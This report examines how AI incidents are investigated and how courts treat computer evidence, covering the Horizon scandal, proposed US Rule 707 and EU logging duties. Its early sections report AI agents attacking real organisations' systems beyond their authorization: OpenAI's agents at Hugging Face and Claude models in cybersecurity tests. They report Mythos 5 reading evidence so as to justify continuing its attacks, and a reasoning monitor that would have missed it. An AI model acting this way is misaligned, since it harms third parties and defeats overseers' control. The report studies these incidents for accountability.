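OpenAI also chose the dates and agreed to the seven questions that METR could investigate, and it could redact non-public information. METR accepted no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Its remit didn't include the extent of the break-in, so the public still relies largely on OpenAI and Hugging Face to learn what the agents took. Hugging Face found no sign of bulk copying in the logs it reviewed, but Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that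 this does not prove that nothing left its systems.

### Separating a misconfiguration from a model's conduct

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its own test records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The models were supposed to attack fictional targets and had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the misconfiguration was in a third party's test environment.

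At first Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures. Claude's written reasoning regularly described the real internet as a simulation, so Claude seemed to have attacked real systems by mistake. In September Anthropic withdrew this explanation and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed.

The misconfiguration explains how the models could reach real systems, but not necessarily why they attacked them. To investigate why, Anthropic restarted the models from points in the original transcripts, often after editing the evidence they saw. If a model attacked only because it thought the target was simulated, it should stop when it sees clearer signs that the target is real.

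| Model | What Anthropic did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Made it clearer that the systems were real | It carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Added clues that nobody had authorized the attack | It attacked significantly less often |
| Internal research model | Reran parts of the incident | It usually carried on, although in the real incident it had stopped |

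In another experiment, Anthropic showed individual tool results from the incident to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the preceding context. The copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system than the model had been during the incident. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in a way that justified continuing. The model's internal activity gave only weak support for this conclusion.

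These experiments are good evidence that the misconfiguration was not the only cause. Isolating the test from the internet would have prevented the harm, and so would a model that stopped when there were signs of a real target. The experiments also show the danger of relying on a model's stated reasons. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads models' reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to treat the systems as simulated.

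Anthropic's count of incidents also changed, from three to four. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed a batch, and the company discovered the fourth incident in August while collecting transcripts for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the search found the four known incidents again but no others as serious. Finding all four is weak evidence of how many incidents the search might miss, because a search that detected only half of all such incidents would still have a 6% chance of finding all four.

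Anthropic published the full Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can judge how clear the signs were that the model was on the real internet. Outsiders can't check the experiments unless they can get the same models without the usual safeguards. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate for at least eight weeks. METR will have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees can share confidential information with it. This is broader access than METR had at OpenAI. The organisations that Claude entered may have their own logs, which METR could compare with Anthropic's transcripts.

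### The unauthorized change to Grok's instructions

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI that answers posts on the social network X. On 14 May 2025 it began replying to unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI announced the next day that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorization at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, bypassing the company's code review. It said it had investigated thoroughly, and promised to publish Grok's prompts, tighten its reviews and monitor the replies around the clock.

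Outsiders could check part of this account. Grok's replies were public, so anyone with saved copies could compare when the strange replies began with the time xAI gave. A changed prompt would also explain why the same subject suddenly appeared in replies about unrelated topics, such as baseball and software. Some replies included the claim that Grok's creators had instructed it to raise the subject, but a model's description of its own instructions is poor evidence of what they were.

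It is much harder to check whether the change was unauthorized, because a change that a manager had approved would have produced the same replies. Only xAI's internal records could show whose account made the change and whether anyone had approved it, and xAI did not name the person or publish those records.

xAI published Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The published text shows what Grok was supposed to be told from then on, but it doesn't prove that the live service uses that text, and it doesn't show what the prompt contained on 14 May. If xAI had released the altered text, outsiders with access to the model could have run the same posts with and without it.

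xAI gave a more testable explanation two months later, after Grok had posted antisemitic replies. It blamed a software update that had fed old instructions to the bot for 16 hours. It quoted the lines it held responsible, and said that it had identified them by experimenting with the instructions. Others could then try those lines themselves.

### The AI tool in the Binance theft

In late October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea (Constantin, 2026, *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*). Binance's own account, given on 3 November, named a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of its internal AI tools (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*).

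The public evidence for the AI tool's part in the theft is this account by the company that owned it. The FBI's finding is about who took the money, so it doesn't confirm what the tool did. Public blockchains record cryptocurrency transfers independently of the exchange, but they don't show why a transfer happened.

A "hijacked" AI tool could mean a stolen login, planted instructions or altered software, and an investigator would need different records to establish each.

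Security specialists differ on how much AI mattered in the Binance theft. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argues that Binance's tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. Other experts believe that North Korean hackers use AI to research and deceive their targets. Neither view establishes whether the theft would have failed without Binance's tool. That depends on what access the thieves already had, which investigators could determine only from detailed logs.

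### Who could contradict the company

| Case | Evidence from outside the company | How far the stated cause was tested |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Hugging Face's logs and HiddenLayer's copies | Matching records identified the operator; the reasons for the agents' conduct rest on transcripts and an association |
| Anthropic's test incidents | Possibly the logs of the organisations entered | Anthropic reran its models with altered evidence |
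| Grok, May 2025 | Public replies on X | xAI published no test |
| Binance | Blockchain transfers and the FBI's attribution | The public account is Binance's own |

Outside evidence was much more useful for establishing whose agent had acted than why, because the company under suspicion held the transcripts, the models and the records of who had changed what. An independent investigator therefore needs access to these as well as to the victim's logs.

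Both companies that involved outside investigators had to correct their earlier accounts with less flattering ones. METR's work raised the count of attacking agents from one or two to about 700, and Anthropic found its fourth incident only because it was preparing material for METR. Where a company's first explanation has never changed, the reason may only be that no outsider has been able to examine the evidence.

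## How courts and regulators treat claims that software worked properly

A court has to rule for one side even when an auditor would report that the cause of a payment is undecided. English courts faced this problem long before AI agents existed, in cases about Horizon, an accounting system that the Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, had to repay any losses they were responsible for. When Horizon showed that a branch should hold more cash than it did, either money had gone missing or the software was wrong. Horizon's figures were often the only evidence of a loss.

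The Post Office generally blamed the sub-postmaster, and it brought many of the prosecutions itself. Biles (2025), in *UK Government Seeks Expert Views On Computer Evidence*, reports more than 700 prosecutions for offences such as theft and false accounting. Dillon, in *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal*, gives a total of over 900, including cases brought by other prosecutors. In 2024 Parliament took the rare step of quashing the convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland by statute.

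### Section 69 and the presumption that replaced it

Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer worked before they could rely on its output. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 set two conditions for using a computer-produced document as evidence of a fact. There had to be no reasonable grounds for thinking that improper use of the computer had made the document inaccurate. The computer must also have been operating properly at all material times, or any fault must not have affected the document's contents.

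In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, recommended repealing section 69 without replacing it. The Commission thought that most computer errors were either obvious or caused by wrong data, and that section 69 did little to detect wrong data. Parliament repealed the section in 1999. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that since 2000 courts have presumed that a computer was operating correctly. If the other side can show that it may not have been, whoever relies on the evidence has to prove that it was.

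Section 69 was weaker than it appeared. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills had been working, and ruled that the witness did not have to be a computer expert. A Post Office manager could probably have said the same of Horizon. The section was also in force throughout the 1990s, when some branches used an earlier program called Capture. In March 2026, Lord Beamish, who campaigns for the sub-postmasters, told the House of Lords that Capture was also faulty and that the Post Office was opposing the first Capture case to reach the Court of Appeal (transcript in Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

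### What the Horizon Issues judgment found

In the 2019 Horizon Issues judgment, Mr Justice Fraser ruled on a civil claim by more than 500 sub-postmasters. He found that the version of Horizon in use until 2010 was not remotely robust, and that its successor was better but still had a significant number of bugs. Bugs had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts. He compared the Post Office's denials to maintaining that the earth is flat.

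One bug came to light in 2015 in Dalmellington, Scotland. A user recorded a delivery of £8,000 in cash, the screen froze, and each further press of the Enter key recorded the delivery again. Horizon counted it four times, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short. Fujitsu, Horizon's supplier, then found 112 such duplicates at 88 branches over five years.

Fujitsu's staff could also add, change or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. The Post Office had denied this for years. Some of the added transactions could look as though the sub-postmaster had made them. For several years, until July 2015, the log of staff with the most powerful access recorded when they logged on and off but not what they did. An investigator could therefore learn from the log that someone could have altered an account, but not whether they had done so.

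The Post Office's expert argued that Horizon had processed so many accounts correctly that a bug was very unlikely to explain any particular claimant's shortfall. The judge rejected the calculation. Such arguments depend on disputed accounts being a random sample, but people usually dispute an account because something about it looks wrong.

The same mistake is easy to make with an agent. Suppose the invoice agent makes 12,000 payments a year and sends one in 10,000 to the wrong account, or about 1.2 a year. If suppliers dispute six payments a year, including all the wrong ones, a disputed payment has about a 20% chance of being wrong, even though the firm could truthfully tell a court that its agent is 99.99% accurate.

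### The arguments over reform

The software reliability specialists Peter Ladkin, Bev Littlewood, Harold Thimbleby and Martyn Thomas argued in 2020 that the legal presumption that a computer was working properly has no basis in engineering. Every large program contains bugs, many of which appear only in rare conditions and produce plausible results, so a user may have no way to tell that anything went wrong.

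The defendant will also find it hard to prove a fault. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that the evidence needed to rebut the presumption is unlikely to be available without access to the system. The law reform charity JUSTICE argued for new admissibility requirements in its briefing on the *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), citing AI and deepfakes as reasons.

The main argument against reform is the burden it would place on the courts. In February 2026 Baroness Levitt, a justice minister, said that criminal courts receive computer evidence every day, including text messages, emails, social media posts, vehicle licensing printouts, medical records and police records of earlier convictions. If prosecutors had to prove each time that the computer had worked, she said, the courts could come "to a standstill". According to Parallel Parliament, she accepted that the presumption can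 be an enormous obstacle for defendants.

Ministers have also blamed the Horizon convictions on the Post Office's failure to disclose evidence, not on the presumption. The Court of Appeal gave this view some support in 2021, when it quashed 39 convictions because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose Horizon's faults. But the presumption makes non-disclosure more damaging. In 2010 the Post Office prosecuted Seema Misra for stealing about £74,000. Her expert could suggest ways in which Horizon might have failed but had little access to its records. That autumn, Post Office and Fujitsu staff had discussed a bug affecting about 60 branches, and recorded in a note of the meeting that it could affect pending court cases. Nobody told the defence, and Misra went to prison. If the Post Office had been required to prove that Horizon worked, its silence would have counted against its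 case.

Ladkin, Littlewood, Thimbleby and other specialists proposed a two-stage procedure in 2021 so that courts would not have to examine every computer in full. The party relying on the evidence would first disclose its list of known errors, records of software changes and security audits. It would have to prove that the system had worked only if these documents gave reason for doubt. A competent software supplier keeps such documents anyway, so the first stage should cost little. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, proposed three tiers of scrutiny and would place the burden on the prosecution.

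### What Parliament did in 2026

The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the presumption between January and April 2025. It proposed to limit any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or an automated fraud alert, and to exclude evidence that a device merely captures or records, such as a text message or a photograph. The supplier's email in the invoice case would count as captured evidence. An agent's log is harder to classify because it records tool calls that a model generated.

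Two attempts to use the Victims and Courts Bill to change the law then failed. Baroness Chakrabarti's Amendment 61, debated in February 2026, would have restored section 69. Parallel Parliament records that she withdrew it after Levitt objected that it was too broad. Levitt saw a stronger case for reform where a conviction rests solely or mainly on computer evidence.

In March Chakrabarti proposed a narrower version, Amendment 21, which would have abolished the presumption but admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, nobody reasonably could, or the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. This would have spared courts from testing the evidence in most of the routine cases on Levitt's list. According to Parallel Parliament, the Conservative spokesman, Lord Keen, told the House that the need to remove the presumption was now clear.

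Lord Arbuthnot, another of the sub-postmasters' campaigners, cited a letter from Levitt saying that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. He observed that criminal courts in those countries had continued to function. But Levitt preferred to act through the rules of criminal procedure, and Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment, as Parallel Parliament records. The Bill became law on 29 April 2026, according to Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Act 2026* (2026), and the presumption remained in place.

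Two days later, the committee that writes those rules discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked. The minutes of the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026) show that it approved a more modest draft for ministers to discuss with the peers. The draft would help courts apply existing law on hearsay in computer records. Under section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, if the accuracy of a machine's statement depends on information a person supplied, the party relying on the statement must prove that the information was accurate. This requirement would help a defendant if a clerk had typed in a wrong figure, but not if the software had miscalculated.

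Even this change was not ready by the summer. The committee's *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* (2026) had no item on computer evidence, and *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, made later that month, did not change the hearsay rules. In September 2026, 17 months after the call for evidence closed, the ministry was still promising on its page to publish a summary of the responses "in due course".

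### Authenticating a machine's output in the United States

American federal courts don't presume that computers work. The party offering a record has to authenticate it by producing enough evidence for a jury to find that the record is what the party claims it is. Rule 901(b)(9) of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a party authenticate a machine's output with evidence that describes the process and shows that it produces an accurate result. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person can certify this in writing instead of testifying, if the other side gets notice and a chance to object. Rule 902(14) lets a qualified person certify a copy of digital data, typically by comparing hashes.

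The bar for admitting a software log as evidence is low. A technician could certify that the invoice firm's harness logs payments accurately, and the judge would probably let the jury see the log. The certificate would describe how the harness normally behaves. SWE-agent, the programming harness that silently dropped some tool calls, recorded most of them correctly, so a technician who had not compared its logs with an outside record might have certified it in good faith.

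Proof that a process gives accurate results is therefore different from proof that it did so in a particular run. For the 48,200 euro payment, proof about the run would have to come from the run itself, for example from the bank's record and the model provider's copy of the context. Rule 901 doesn't require proof about the particular run. The opponent may still argue to the jury that the log is wrong, but must first find a reason to think so.

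### Proposed Rule 707

Human experts already face a stricter test. Under Rule 702, the party calling an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and that the expert has applied those methods reliably to the case. A party that offers a program's conclusion without an expert may avoid this test.

The judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules spent three years studying AI evidence and published a proposal in August 2025 to close this gap. Its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) contains the text of proposed Rule 707, which would cover machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert, if Rule 702 would apply to the same evidence from a human witness. The court could admit the evidence only if it met Rule 702's requirements. The output of "simple scientific instruments" would be exempt.

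For an agent, the rule's most useful requirement would be that the method was reliably applied to the facts, because this concerns the disputed occasion as well as the general method. But the rule would not cover everything in an agent's log. An entry recording a transfer at 9:14 is not an expert opinion, while a fraud detector's finding that the invoice was genuine, or a language model's analysis of why the agent paid it, would be much closer to one.

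Nearly every side objected to the proposal. The American Bar Association called it redundant because the rules on expert testimony already handle sophisticated computer analysis, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The trial lawyers' association AAJ (2026) feared that it would cover ordinary records that lawyers routinely use without calling an expert, such as the audit trails of medical records in malpractice cases and electronic timecards in overtime cases. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts for the committee, had argued in October 2025 that courts would apply the rule only to machine output that imitates human thinking, but AAJ was less confident that they would do so consistently.

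The criminal defence lawyers' association, NACDL (2026), raised the opposite objection, that the rule assumes there will be no expert and so creates a route for admitting AI evidence without one. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) supported the rule's aims but also argued that its wording would encourage unreliable evidence. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered that courts can already admit AI evidence without an expert. She suggested that the rule cover "computer-generated conclusions" instead of all machine-generated evidence, as Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports. Her wording would address much of AAJ's concern, because a timecard's record of hours is not a conclusion.

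Thomas Allman, a former corporate lawyer, doubted that parties would routinely offer generative AI output without an expert. In his testimony for the committee's *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026), he proposed a separate rule under which courts would presume unreliable black-box evidence inadmissible unless there was good cause to admit it. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, discusses a more radical change, abolishing the existing rule on machine processes.

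On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to recommend Rule 707 for adoption. Its chair, Judge Furman (2026), explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that the committee will keep studying a revised draft and the problem of deepfakes. The judiciary's next set of proposed rules, published in August in U.S. Courts' *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026), did not include Rule 707. The committee scheduled a conference with technical experts for 15 October 2026. Until the committee agrees on a text and that text receives the remaining approvals, Rules 901 and 902 continue to govern the authentication of an agent's log.

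### Logging duties in the European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, useful records should exist before any dispute begins. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor how the system works in use. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 sets a similar requirement for organisations that use the systems.

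An investigator needs much more than these duties require. Neither article requires a hash chain, an outside copy or the random seed, although the Act has a general cybersecurity requirement. Six months is also short for a financial dispute, since an English supplier has six years to sue over an unpaid invoice.

European standards bodies are still working on the technical standards for logging. Once the European Commission formally adopts a standard as a reference, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. Until then, each company has to decide for itself what an adequate log contains. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for sensitive uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

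An agent that pays suppliers' invoices is probably not high-risk under the Act, so Articles 12 and 19 would not apply to it even then. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. It doesn't expressly mention refusing claims, so an insurer might argue that its claims agent is outside the list too.

### When the defendant keeps the evidence

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive addresses the problem Misra faced, though only in civil cases. It treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage. But if the claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence.

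If the manufacturer doesn't comply, or if the product breached mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, the court must presume that the product was defective. The directive's preamble cites the lack of a legally required logging function as an example of such a breach, so Article 12 could have some force in private claims. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, a claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its causal role, is likely.

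The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions. They put a manufacturer that loses or withholds the log at a legal disadvantage, but they don't establish what the software did. English criminal law gives the owner of a system less reason to look for its faults, because it presumes that the system worked properly until someone else finds evidence of a fault.

The invoice firm could not use the directive to recover its 48,200 euros, because only natural persons can claim. The directive also limits claims to certain kinds of harm, such as injury, damage to private property or the loss of personal data, so a purely financial loss is not covered. The firm would have to rely on its contract with the agent's supplier or on national law.

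### Rulings on what software agents did

Courts have decided few disputes about AI agents, and the best-known rulings didn't depend on finding a technical cause. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer after its chatbot gave him wrong information about discounted fares. The airline was responsible for what appeared on its website, so the tribunal didn't need to find out why the chatbot made the mistake.

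In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a trading program sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price after a fault on the exchange. The exchange cancelled the trades, but Singapore's Court of Appeal held that it had no right to. To decide whether there had been a legally relevant mistake, the court looked at what the programmer knew and believed, because the program did only what he had written. That approach would be hard to apply to a language model, because nobody writes its decisions in advance.

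In March 2026 a federal judge in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, whose AI agent shopped on Amazon through customers' accounts. The customers had given the agent permission, but Amazon had not. The dispute was about who could authorize the agent, and nobody had to prove that it had worked properly.

### The invoice payment in court

The party that has to prove a fact bears the burden of proof, and the standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be. In an English civil case, the standard is the balance of probabilities, which means the fact must be more likely true than not. In a criminal case, the prosecution has to make the jury sure of guilt. American courts call these standards preponderance of the evidence and proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

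If the supplier sues for its 48,200 euros, it may hardly matter whether the agent paid a thief because of a bug, hidden text in the invoice or a dishonest clerk. The firm has to prove that it paid the supplier, and paying a thief does not normally settle the debt. The firm might have a defence if the supplier was responsible for the false bank details, for example because it had ignored warnings that a thief was using its mailbox.

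The cause matters when the firm tries to recover its loss from someone else. Suppose the evidence makes it 60% likely that a defect in the agent changed the account number and 40% likely that the clerk did. The firm could win a civil claim against the agent's supplier if the contract makes the supplier liable for such defects. If the probabilities were reversed, the firm could win a claim against the clerk. If the log for the hour when the number changed is missing and neither explanation is more than 50% likely, the firm loses both claims because it has to prove each one.

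To convict the clerk, a prosecutor would need to show far more than a 60% chance of guilt. But suppose the prosecution's proof of fraud is the harness's log, which records that someone using the clerk's login typed the new account number. An English court would presume that the harness had logged this correctly unless the clerk could point to evidence that it might not have. This would put the clerk in much the same position as a sub-postmaster with an unexplained shortfall.

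Such evidence could be a gap in the log, a notice from the model's provider about a bug that week, or a mismatch between the log and the provider's copy of the context. The prosecution would then have to prove that the harness had worked. An intact hash chain would not be enough, because it shows only that nobody changed the entry after the harness wrote it. The prosecution would also have to exclude the possibility that a thief had used the clerk's password, which even a correct log would leave open.

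The amount that the prosecution must prove about the harness before the jury sees its log depends on the rule in force.

| Rule | What the party relying on the log has to show |
|---|---|
| Section 69, until 2000 | The computer was working properly, or its faults did not affect the record |
| English presumption today | Nothing, unless there is evidence of a possible fault |
| Amendment 21, withdrawn | If there is a reasonable challenge, enough to satisfy the court that the evidence is reliable |
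| US Rule 901(b)(9) | Enough for a jury to find that the process produces an accurate result |
| Proposed US Rule 707 | For conclusions that would otherwise need an expert, that a reliable method was probably applied reliably in this case |

The clerk's lawyers should ask early for the harness's list of known bugs, its change history and the provider's copies of the model calls. The provider may delete its copies within weeks, and without them the clerk may be unable to raise the doubt needed to rebut the presumption.
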